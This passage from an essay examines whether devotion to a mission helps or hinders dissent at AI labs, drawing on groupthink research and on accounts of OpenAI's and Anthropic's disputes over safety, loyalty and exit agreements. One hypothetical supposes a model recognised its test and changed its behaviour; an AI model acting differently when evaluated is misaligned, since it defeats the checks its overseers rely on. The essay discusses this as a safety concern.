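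Turner and colleagues (1992) tested supposed causes of poor group decisions in three experiments with small groups. They gave some groups a shared identity and led some to expect that a poor performance would reflect badly on them. Groups with both the identity and the threat tended to make worse decisions. In the last experiment, these groups did better if the researchers had given them an excuse for failure in advance. Turner and colleagues concluded that the members had been protecting a flattering image of their group. This result is the most favorable to Janis, and it is relevant to labs that outsiders accuse of recklessness. But it supports a narrower claim than his, that shared identity combined with a threat to the group's image tends to worsen decisions, and the group members had only just met.

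Aldag and Fuller (1993) argued that the evidence gave little support to the full groupthink model, in which the causes, symptoms and faults all appear together. They thought the model was too deterministic and objected that groupthink research had concentrated on fiascos. They proposed a broader model of group problem-solving that leaves open whether cohesion helps or harms. In a 1998 review, James Esser credited the theory with prompting much useful research, but he too found no consistent support for cohesion as a cause. He found better evidence for faults in how the group works, such as a leader announcing a preferred solution early.

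In 2005, Robert Baron, one of the researchers behind the eyewitness experiment, accepted that three decades of research had largely failed to connect Janis's proposed causes of groupthink to its symptoms. He thought this was because the symptoms are so common. People censor themselves and mistake silence for agreement even in ordinary committees with no crisis and no special closeness. He suggested that the symptoms need only some identification with the group, a visible group opinion, and members who aren't confident in their own judgement.

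Janis's list of symptoms is still a useful description of things that go wrong in meetings, and a leader who states a preference early seems to make them worse. The claim that close groups are especially prone to them has held up badly. A visitor can't conclude that a lab's staff are afraid to disagree just because they are devoted to each other and to their work. If Baron is right, the visitor should also expect plenty of self-censorship at a company with no mission.

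### Packer's case for loyal dissent

Packer's normative conflict model is largely about members who speak up because they care about the group, a case Janis said little about. *Loyal rebels?* (2017), which applies the model to workplaces, defines normative conflict as a gap that a member perceives between what the group does and some better standard. When people see no such gap, those who identify strongly with the group conform more than those who don't, which is the usual finding in this research.

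Packer expects this pattern to reverse once they do see a gap. Objecting takes effort and may lose a member her colleagues' goodwill. Someone who cares little about the group has no reason to accept that, so she keeps quiet or drifts away. Someone who cares a lot may object because she thinks the group is worth the trouble. Or she may decide that a quarrel would hurt the group more than the bad practice does and go along unhappily, which Packer calls uneasy conformity.

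Packer tested the idea in *Avoiding Groupthink* (2009) by measuring how strongly participants identified with their group, how harmful they privately thought a group norm was, and how much concern they expressed in public. Strong identifiers who were privately worried said so whether or not they expected others to agree, while weak identifiers tended to stay silent. If attachment to a group mainly made people afraid of upsetting it, we would expect nearly the opposite. But Packer didn't assign participants to identify strongly or weakly, so strong and weak identifiers may have differed in other ways, such as confidence.

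Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, added four studies. In one, people recalled disagreements within their own groups, and those who identified strongly with their group reported speaking up for its sake. In two experiments, strong identifiers were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. The last study found the same pattern in opinions people expressed in what they believed was an online chat room.

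*The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (Packer, 2010) describes the design in more detail. It combines part of the data from one of these experiments with data from a similar unpublished one, covering 145 students at the University of Toronto in total. The students read that 84 per cent of their fellow students took a fairly relaxed view of plagiarism, or wanted to limit free speech on campus. They wrote down how this opinion could harm either the student body as a whole or individual students. Then they rated how willing they were to oppose it publicly, for instance by giving a speech or writing to a student newspaper.

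Among students who had written about harm to the group, each extra point of identification with the group was associated with about 0.31 points more willingness to dissent, with both measured on six-point scales. Among those who had written about harm to individuals, the figure was -0.15, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no relationship. Boldness alone doesn't easily explain this difference, since if strong identifiers were simply bolder, they should also have been more willing to speak up about harm to individuals. But the students only reported their willingness to dissent and weren't then given a chance to do it.

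A more serious limitation is that the researchers told the students to think about harm, whereas at a lab somebody has to notice it unprompted. Packer says a dissenter needs both the ability to arrive at a different view and the motivation to express it. His experiments show that identification can provide the motivation. Janis worried mostly about the ability, since a person who has helped to explain away the scores no longer has a doubt to express. Packer thinks identification may make members more alert to problems in their group, but it might equally make them reluctant to see any. The Toronto experiment can't settle this because the students didn't have to notice the harm themselves.

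In another of Packer's studies, most people voiced no disagreement even though doing so carried little risk. He had 33 students at Ohio State University read messages praising the campus drinking culture, supposedly from three other students in a chat room, and write a reply that the others would see. About 32 per cent expressed disagreement. How strongly they identified with the university made no reliable difference, though with so few people only a large difference would have shown up. Students who scored high on both conscientiousness and openness to experience, a measure of curiosity and independent thinking, were the most likely to disagree, but even they had only about a 50 per cent chance of doing so. Packer acknowledges that a nearly anonymous chat room may make dissent easier.

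Two later papers are especially relevant to labs, and they suggest opposite effects. *To dissent and protect* hypothesized that strong identifiers who disagree with their group are more willing to say so than weak identifiers, but only when the group's position makes people anxious about the group's future. A study of Republicans who disagreed with opinions common in their party supported this. Staff who think a bad release could ruin their lab, or do much worse, have this kind of anxiety. But Packer's *On not airing our dirty laundry* (2014) reports, in its subtitle, that "intergroup contexts suppress ingroup criticism among strongly identified group members". In other words, committed members may hold back criticism of their own group when they are thinking about a rival group. The race argument draws attention to both the danger and the rival, so it could encourage the engineer to speak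 and discourage her in the same meeting.

Even if the engineer speaks out of loyalty, her colleagues may not see it that way. The reactions to dissenters described earlier depend on what other people think the dissenter's motives are. *Redefining Loyalty* distinguishes loyalty as acting for the group's good from loyalty as fitting in with its norms and values. The engineer is acting for the group's good, but her manager may be judging how well she fits in. Packer's theory is about why members dissent, so it doesn't predict how her colleagues will react.

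### Hirschman on leaving and complaining

Packer's weakly committed members can leave, but his experiments don't focus on leaving, and students can't easily leave their university during a half-hour study. The economist Albert Hirschman put the choice between leaving and complaining at the centre of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can exit, by going elsewhere, or use voice, by trying to change it from within. Hirschman noticed that easy exit can weaken voice. He suggested that competition from lorries was partly why the Nigerian railways performed badly for years, because the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had already moved their goods to the road.

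Loyalty can give people a reason to speak up. A loyal member doesn't leave at the first disappointment, because she is attached to the organisation and hopes that she or somebody else can put things right. But Hirschman didn't think loyalty had to make leaving unthinkable. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave, so her voice is strongest when she is reluctant to go but the leaders know that she might.

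Hirschman also acknowledged that loyalty can delay voice. People who sacrificed a lot to join a group may not want to admit that it is going wrong, because they would also have to admit that they chose badly. They deceive themselves and stay quiet for a while. Once they can no longer deceive themselves, they may complain harder than anyone, because they have so much at stake. Janis and Packer could therefore both be right about the same person at different times.

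Hirschman's discussion of leaving is especially relevant to labs that think their work will affect everyone. He thought that members of an organisation with wide effects have a special reason to stay and fight, because they can't escape those effects by leaving. Someone who stops buying a bad brand of car is rid of the problem, but a parent who takes a child out of a failing public school still lives among the people it educates badly. An engineer who believes that her lab could cause a catastrophe is in the parent's position to an extreme degree, because resigning would end her involvement but wouldn't protect her.

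Writing during the Vietnam War, Hirschman described how this reasoning goes wrong for officials who disagreed with American policy but stayed in government. The worse the policy became, the more an official could persuade himself that the country needed him on the inside. He could postpone his resignation indefinitely, and the government could continue without taking his objections very seriously. A safety researcher who tells herself that someone worse would replace her may be right, but she could make the same argument every year, whatever the lab did.

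*Voices of Loyal Members* notes that Packer's theory and the exit-or-voice account agree on one point: people who identify strongly with their organisation are likely to hold higher status in it, which gives them more confidence. That is plausible at a lab, where the people who have been there longest are often the most attached to it and have the easiest access to the chief executive. It also makes their loyalty hard to separate from their rank, because an early employee who objects to a launch may be braver than a new one or may just be much harder to fire.

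### Who would speak, go quiet or leave at a lab

Suppose the engineer, who joined for the mission, and a programmer, who joined for the salary, both see the strange scores. Janis's theory gives more reason to worry about the engineer. Her team is close-knit and a rival is near, so if the chief executive has already announced the date, she may talk herself out of her doubt or keep quiet to preserve the group's agreement. The theory predicts little about the programmer, but if he cares less about belonging, he might find it easier to ask the awkward question.

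Packer would expect the reverse, provided the engineer thinks the release would damage the lab's mission. She would speak up, while the programmer would stay quiet because he doesn't see it as his concern. If things got bad enough, he would take another job. Hirschman would also expect her to speak up, and to stay longer than the programmer. She would leave once she had lost hope of changing anything, and by then she would probably have raised her objection several times.

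It is harder to predict whether the sceptic will speak up. If he is attached to the lab and thinks it is harming itself by wasting money and talent on a mistake, Packer would expect him to speak. But the attachment at these labs is often to the very belief he rejects. If losing that belief has also weakened his attachment, he would tend to go quiet and look for another job even if nobody had pressured him, and his silence would look the same as silence caused by fear.

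Whether commitment makes people speak up also depends on the type of harm. In the Toronto experiment, people who identified strongly with the group were no more willing than others to object on behalf of individuals. If this carries over to AI labs, devotion to a lab would make staff more willing to say that it is betraying its purpose, but would have less effect on their willingness to complain that it overworks its contractors. A mission to benefit humanity might make this distinction less clear, because staff could see harm to outsiders as a failure of the group. That would depend on whether they identify with the company or the cause. An engineer who identifies with the cause can see the company as deviating from it. No study has tested this at an AI lab.

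A lab could compare these accounts by asking staff how strongly they identify with it well before a contested launch, asking them privately about the risk at the time, and recording who objects. The private question is essential because some people stay silent because they have no doubts. If committed staff speak up more often than equally worried colleagues who are less committed, Packer is right about that lab. If they speak up less often, Janis is closer to the truth.

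Even then, a worried and committed employee's silence wouldn't refute Packer, because his theory allows for uneasy conformity. The theory is therefore harder to disprove than it first appears, so anyone who applies it to a lab should say beforehand when they expect a loyal member to object and when they expect her to keep quiet. They could use the race argument to do this. If the rival announced that it was pulling out, an engineer who had kept quiet to protect the lab would have much less reason to stay silent and might ask for her two weeks, while a colleague who had persuaded himself that the scores were fine would still have nothing to ask for.

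## What do insiders say about pressure to conform at OpenAI?

The engineer with the strange scores is invented, but people who worked at OpenAI have described, sometimes under oath, real disputes over safety and loyalty there. Few of them are neutral. Some have held shares in the company, some have joined its competitors, and others gave evidence in the lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival lab. People who leave angry also have more reason to publish than people who stay or leave happy, so these accounts can't show how common an experience was.

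### Loyalty and leaks in the early years

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days in OpenAI's office when it was still a small research lab. In *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World*, Hao (2020) reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive and mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond. Half of them bet on 15 years or less, but their estimates differed widely, so in 2020 an employee could apparently hold an unusual view of the date without much trouble.

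The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted Hao's finding that the Charter had taken on a quasi-religious quality. A passage from her report, based on employees' accounts and quoted in Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (2020), describes a company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image, and retaining the loyalty of its employees". She also described a pay scale under which staff were expected to absorb the Charter and, at the higher levels, to hold their colleagues to it. A company may reasonably reward people for taking its principles seriously, but under such a scale managers grade employees on their commitment to the mission.

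Hao's 2025 book, *Empire of AI*, describes an email Altman sent to staff in response to her article. He wrote that she had made a fair criticism about the gap between OpenAI's image and its reality, but that the most serious issue was the leak of internal documents, which the company was already investigating. An employer can object to a leak without objecting to dissent, but an employee who read that email would have learned that talking to a reporter was dangerous.

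The book also describes two camps inside the company. Hao calls them the Doomers, who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the Boomers, who wanted to build and release it quickly. A lab with two opposing camps may still have conformity within each one, and an outsider who hears only the two sides arguing would miss it.

### The weekend that Altman was out

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within a week. The critics in this case were board members, and much of the pressure to conform came from staff.

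Ilya Sutskever was a co-founder, the chief scientist and one of the directors who voted to fire Altman. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, he testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct in a disappearing email. He hadn't shown it to Altman because he felt that if Altman knew of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". This is good evidence that one of the most powerful people at OpenAI was afraid to criticise the chief executive openly. It is weaker evidence that his fear was justified, because he conceded in the deposition that he had relied on what another executive, Mira Murati, told him and hadn't checked several of the claims with the people involved.

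The same deposition also shows Sutskever objecting to an article critical of OpenAI that Helen Toner, a fellow director, had published in October 2023. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at one point supported the idea. Asked about the article two years later, he recalled that she had praised Anthropic but couldn't recall what she had criticised. A director's public remarks can hurt a company in ways that an engineer's question in a meeting can't, so Sutskever had a respectable reason to object. Still, in his testimony about the article he discussed whether she should have published it, but not whether she was right.

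Staff had been arguing about safety before the firing, as The Information reported, and at a hurried company meeting afterwards at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". Another director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, later testified at the trial that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If they did, people at the top of the company were openly alleging betrayal. But McCauley was repeating what others had told the board, and employees who had received almost no explanation for the firing might also have come up with the word "coup" themselves.

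### Why almost everyone signed

By Monday the staff had written to the board. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reported more than 730 signers. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so roughly 95 per cent had signed. They said they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. They also accused the board of having "undermined our mission and company" (*OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, The Irish Times, 2023).

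The directors could appeal to the mission too. Sutskever testified that the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. A charity that exists to protect humanity from a dangerous technology could in principle do so by closing, but that is hard to tell people whose jobs depend on its staying open. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he didn't think these were among them.

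Staff also had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that the lead investor was still pursuing the deal, assuming it could lure Altman back. Best of AI, summarising a report by Business Insider, put base salaries at typically $300,000 or more and equity packages at $2 million over four years. An employee could have signed the letter for purely financial reasons, without thinking about the mission.

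Some employees felt pressure from colleagues. Wccftech, relaying the same report, cited current and former staff who said that the threat to join Microsoft had been a bluff and that some people had felt pushed to sign. These sources were anonymous, and the report doesn't specify how many people felt that way. Some very likely did, because once several hundred colleagues had signed, a missing name would have stood out, and anyone who held back was taking a risk on a board that had explained very little.

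Many signers clearly meant it, though. AIPressRoom carried a report that some employees signed even though their right to work in the country was tied to OpenAI. Boris Power, the head of applied research, wrote that he would lose his visa if he resigned, and added, "These are details—onwards with the mission!" Someone in that position who cared only about the money or pleasing colleagues would have had good reason not to sign.

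Sutskever signed the letter too. According to The Irish Times, staff had pressed him over the weekend to change sides. He wrote in a public post, reproduced by DailyAI, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." At the trial he gave a narrower reason for signing, to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his own shares. So the letter's best-known signer hadn't necessarily changed his mind about Altman, and others may have signed for the same reason. Nobody held a secret ballot, which might have distinguished them from the signers who supported Altman.

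The letter shows how uncomfortable it could have been that weekend to agree with the board. An employee who worried about safety and thought the directors had a point would have been disagreeing with nearly everyone she worked with, and she might also have cost them a lot of money. The letter is a poor example of a company silencing its critics, because hundreds of employees openly defied their board and won.

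### The agreements that leavers had to sign

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI told departing employees to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. An engineer at OpenAI received much of her pay as equity, which vested, or became hers, after she had worked there long enough. If she resigned that spring, her exit papers would have come with a letter giving her 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days.

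The release contained a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, that bound former employees "for the rest of their lives", in Piper's words, quoted by Willison. A separate provision made the agreement secret, so even admitting it existed was a breach. If the engineer refused to sign, or signed and then broke her promise, she could lose all her vested equity. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes a choice between millions of dollars already earned and the right to criticise, and notes that such a severe term is fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley. Many companies offer leavers extra money for a promise of silence, whereas OpenAI was threatening to take back money that leavers already had.

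The secrecy provision probably did as much harm as the ban on criticism. Staff still at OpenAI couldn't learn from former colleagues what awaited them, and outsiders couldn't tell a contented former employee from one keeping quiet to protect her savings. So former staff's silence before May 2024 is almost no evidence of what they thought of OpenAI.

Altman apologised within days. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if someone refused to sign. He said that he hadn't known about the provision but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* describes leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because he and other senior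 executives had signed papers that put leavers' equity at risk. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it does show that he had been given it. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit papers and released former staff from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

OpenAI may well never have taken back a single share, but the threat could work as long as departing employees believed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on the governance team who left in April 2024, believed it and refused to sign anyway, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. Few people would do that, so the policy was an effective restraint on everyone else.

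Former employees became much more outspoken afterwards. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in April 2025 twelve of them asked the court to consider their views on the company's restructuring, and that one called Altman a "person of low integrity". OpenAI replied that its non-profit would remain and that its mission wouldn't change. The filing shows that people who would once have been barred from speaking out now felt free to do so, but not that they were right about Altman, and they were supporting one side of a lawsuit.

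### Losing the argument over safety

On the day Piper's first report appeared, Jan Leike explained on X why he had resigned. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also said that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

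Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for a long time and had finally reached a breaking point. He didn't say that anyone had questioned his loyalty. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. On this evidence, Leike lost an argument about resources, as department heads often do, and thought the stakes were too high to accept it. OpenAI broke up the team, and Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work. As he left, he also told his colleagues to take AGI more seriously, so his criticism appealed to a belief that had brought many of them to OpenAI. This fits Packer's theory of loyal dissent, though Leike ended up leaving.

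Rosie Campbell told a similar story in court in 2026, as a witness for Musk. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. In late 2024 the company told her it was dissolving the team. Its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about, so she left. The Mendocino Voice quotes her as saying that it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work being done". Companies dissolve teams for many reasons, and they don't usually offer other work to people they consider traitors. But the effect on internal criticism may be much the same, because the lab loses people who could raise objections as part of their ordinary work.

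Kokotajlo made a more specific complaint in an August 2024 interview. He said there had been a chilling effect on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. This sounds more like editorial control than fear of punishment. The pressure he described would fall mainly on findings about those risks, though any company checks what its staff publish and OpenAI had commercial secrets to protect. Former members of OpenAI's economic research team later made a similar complaint, which the company disputes.

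By then Kokotajlo had helped to organise *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024. Eleven of its thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The letter argued that whistleblower laws are not enough, because many of the dangers aren't yet illegal. It asked AI companies to make four commitments:

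- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or use vested equity to punish it.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent body.
- They would allow staff, past and present, to raise such concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against someone who released confidential information about risks after the other routes had failed.

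OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline. The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept because it would let an employee decide for herself that the internal process had failed and then publish material the company considered secret. The four employees who signed anonymously thought it unsafe to put their names to a request for permission to speak, although they may have been wrong about the consequences.

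### Accounts of open argument

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had founded a software company, worked at OpenAI for about a year and helped to launch Codex, its coding agent. He published *Reflections on OpenAI* on calv.info three weeks after he left in 2025. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that the lab suppresses disagreement. He wrote that good ideas could come from anyone, small groups started projects without asking permission, and "the best ideas do tend to win". When he asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one. He thought that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. He attributed most senior departures to the company's growth. It had tripled in size in a year, so nearly all its leaders were doing a very different job from the one they had held two or three years earlier.

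He also described the pressures at OpenAI, which he called "a very secretive place" where the stakes felt high and staff watched Meta, Google and Anthropic closely. His team built Codex in seven weeks, working most nights until eleven or midnight, because "every week counted". An engineer who asked for a two-week delay would have been asking to lengthen the project by more than a quarter.

French-Owen never says that he opposed a launch, so his account shows how OpenAI treated new ideas but tells us little about how it treated objections. A company can welcome engineers' projects and still resist attempts to stop one. He also writes that he might go back one day, which gave him some reason to be kind. He saw many people working on safety, more of them on practical risks such as abuse and bioweapons than on the risk of an AI seeking power. He says that most of this work went unpublished and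 that OpenAI should do more to release it. That supports part of what Kokotajlo said, but French-Owen doesn't claim that anyone was suppressing the research, and staff may simply have been too busy to write it up.

OpenAI served subpoenas, legal demands for documents, on several small non-profits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on a California AI safety law. In October 2025, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of using its legal fight with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Fortune (2025) reported that Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, replied publicly in a personal capacity. He began "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career I will say", and went on to say only that this didn't seem great. The Decoder treated his thread as a sign of resistance within the company. Achiam warned against OpenAI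 becoming a power that people feared, and he made clear how much he believed in the company and its mission.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas by saying that Encode had taken Musk's side in court and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding it. That may be a poor excuse for sending legal papers to three people, but Kwon was answering the criticism, and he did not question Achiam's loyalty. TheZvi's *OpenAI #15* quotes Steven Adler, a former employee, who suspected that almost nobody at OpenAI had known about the subpoenas. If so, many employees had said nothing because they didn't know there was anything to object to.

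Achiam kept his job. A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), gives his later title as chief futurist and says that he left in July 2026. It doesn't link his departure to the thread. It also reports that in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three researchers over their handling of sensitive information, he publicly asked for a better explanation. His case may be reassuring, because he criticised his employer publicly and stayed for another nine months. But he was a senior figure whose job was to think about the mission, and if even he saw a career risk in such a mild remark, a junior engineer might reasonably see a bigger one.

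Groups of staff have also objected openly. Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reported that hours after Altman announced a deal with the Pentagon, nearly 100 employees signed a letter supporting the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had defended against the department. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) covers another dispute, over political donations, using messages from the company's internal Slack.

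The most recent account, and one of the best informed, comes from David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* quotes his essay for The Atlantic of 3 October 2026, in which he wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had paused training that summer and again in September, which gives the reply some support.

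Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson's complaint that safety work at OpenAI starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He attributed this to people who had succeeded through extreme confidence and didn't find humility natural. If he is right, colleagues will listen politely to a worried employee and tell her that they can fix the problem after the launch, so nobody has to threaten her. Some readers online focused on Robinson himself, and 凤凰网 reports a suggestion that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they have sold. It is fair to ask that of a witness, but the answer wouldn't show whether OpenAI is careful enough.

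### Restraint, sidelining and charges of disloyalty

The strongest evidence is of legal and financial restraint, because it comes from documents. Under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company, and Altman apologised for the provision. Rumours of it may also have made current staff more cautious, but no account shows that this happened.

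Leike and Campbell both give first-hand accounts of a company that left less and less room for their work, and Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing is similar. Three people from related teams may have seen the same real shift in priorities. They may also have overrated the importance of their own field, as specialists tend to. Reducing the room for such work can discourage other researchers even if nobody is called disloyal. An ambitious researcher who sees the company close two safety teams in a year can infer which projects have a future there.

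Few people have directly reported that someone at OpenAI answered a criticism by attacking the critic's loyalty, which is surprising given how many have left and written about the company. Employees in Hao's account described a company preoccupied with loyalty, which is not quite the same. The "evil coup" calls would count, but McCauley knew of them only from others. Managers could be making such remarks in unreported private meetings, and the exit agreements would have kept some remarks from becoming public until 2024. The case with the strongest evidence is the talk about removing Toner, which Sutskever described under oath, but she was a director who had praised a competitor in print.

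## Does a safety mission make objections easier to raise at Anthropic?

Anthropic, the competitor that Toner had praised, presents itself as the most safety-minded of the leading labs. If the engineer with the strange scores worked there, she wouldn't have to persuade anyone that AI can be dangerous, which should make it easier to ask for a delay. But many of her colleagues would also accept the race argument, so they might think a delay would make the world more dangerous.

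### A company founded by people who left

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had helped lead OpenAI's work on large language models. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, he argued while at OpenAI that it should scale up its models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. So he was already defending speed as a way to be careful before he co-founded Anthropic.

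Anthropic's history helps its critics. The founders left their previous employer because they thought it was going wrong, so their successors can't easily claim that responsible people never do the same. But the founders responded by starting a more careful company. Someone who thinks that company is also going wrong has no obvious place to go next, unless she leaves the industry.

The staff's shared vocabulary should help too. Suppose the engineer suspects that her scores look odd because the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Her colleagues at Anthropic would already know what she meant, whereas at many companies she would first have to explain why anyone should take this seriously. But a worry everyone shares is also easy to acknowledge and set aside. Her manager can sincerely tell her that he is very worried about the same thing and still keep the launch date.

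### The race argument, premise by premise

Anthropic's leaders and staff have defended the company's strategy in various ways. In full, the race argument goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. Superintelligence could be catastrophic, so it matters a great deal how its builders behave.
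3. A careful builder reduces the danger, by working out how to control the technology and by showing competitors that caution is affordable.
4. A company at the frontier can do this much better than one that has fallen behind.
5. Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would otherwise lead.
6. If Anthropic slowed down alone, those companies would catch up and everyone would be less safe.

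The conclusion is that Anthropic should stay at the frontier, although it regards the technology as a possible threat to everyone alive.

Amodei calls the third and fourth premises the "race to the top". In an October 2026 post, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he wrote that building the technology responsibly can "raise the bar for the entire industry". *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds a political version, in which leading on AI gives a company a say in policy in Washington. For the sixth premise, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* (Olson) quotes a June post in which Anthropic welcomed the idea of a slowdown but warned that one which "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe.

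Critics can reject some of these premises without rejecting the company. An employee worried about safety may reject the first because she thinks governments could stop the race if companies pressed them to, and she can ask Anthropic to press harder. Nate Soares, a longstanding critic of attempts to build superintelligence, makes this demand in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is sure that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they would do it more safely than others must also try everything to change the circumstances that seem to require it, though he is unsure whether building it for that reason is moral. Amodei went some way towards meeting this demand in June 2026, when he publicly argued that governments should be able to block the release of a model.

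The fourth premise is a matter of degree. Amodei claims that his strategy is "hugely more effective" at the frontier, so it is still possible to ask how close to the frontier Anthropic needs to be. One of Anthropic's outside critics has complained about a cruder version, a comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". If that were literally true, only first place would be close enough, and Anthropic could never accept a delay that put it behind a competitor, whatever its tests had found.

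Rejecting the third premise is more serious. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it may not matter much who builds one first. Olson asks why an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, would be safer if it started at Anthropic. An employee with this doubt can stay only if she expects somebody to find a method of control in time.

A critic can hardly reject the fifth premise without rejecting the company, because without it Anthropic is one more competitor in a race it considers dangerous. Denying it also means telling her colleagues that they are less careful than they think. The premise is hard for staff to check, because they see their own lab from the inside and its rivals mostly through the news. Any of the six premises could turn out to be false, so Olson's claim that the whole argument is circular and unfalsifiable seems too strong. But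 the fifth becomes very difficult to test if staff excuse each lapse at Anthropic by assuming that a rival would have done worse.

The engineer can accept all six premises and still want a two-week delay, because staying at the frontier doesn't require releasing this model on this date. She can cite Mythos, a family of models that are unusually good at finding security flaws, as a precedent. Amodei says that Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards. He thinks the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting.

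### Hiring for the mission

Ivan Vendrov joined Anthropic in a junior role in the winter of 2022. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls telling a co-founder after his interviews that the government wouldn't act on AI until far too late. The co-founder told him he was wrong, because serious people in Washington were watching closely, and added, "I speak to them regularly. They trust me." Looking back, Vendrov thinks this was when he decided to join.

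So a candidate could contradict a founder and still get the job. But the founder answered with private knowledge that a new employee couldn't check, and Vendrov found this attractive. A recruiter then asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. Such a pledge reduces an employee's personal gain from keeping quiet, but it also gives an unselfish person a charitable reason to want the company's value to rise. Vendrov warns that he is reconstructing conversations from memory, that emotional moments are the easiest to remember, and that he can't say what Anthropic is like as a whole.

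Once people have joined, they hear a great deal from the chief executive. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), relaying The Washington Post, describes Amodei leading through essays, long Slack messages and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". The Post credits him with establishing a "constellation of beliefs". Such talks give people the leader's view before they have worked out their own, and the groupthink research gives some reason to worry about this. But his essays also give employees written reasoning that they can quote when they disagree with him.

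The Week's *Anthropic* summarises another part of the Post's report, in which a former employee said many staff think it "responsible" for the firm to acquire more power because they believe they are building AI for the benefit of all humanity. People who think this way will find it hard to see a gap between what is good for Anthropic and what is good for the world, and Packer's loyal dissenters object only when they see such a gap.

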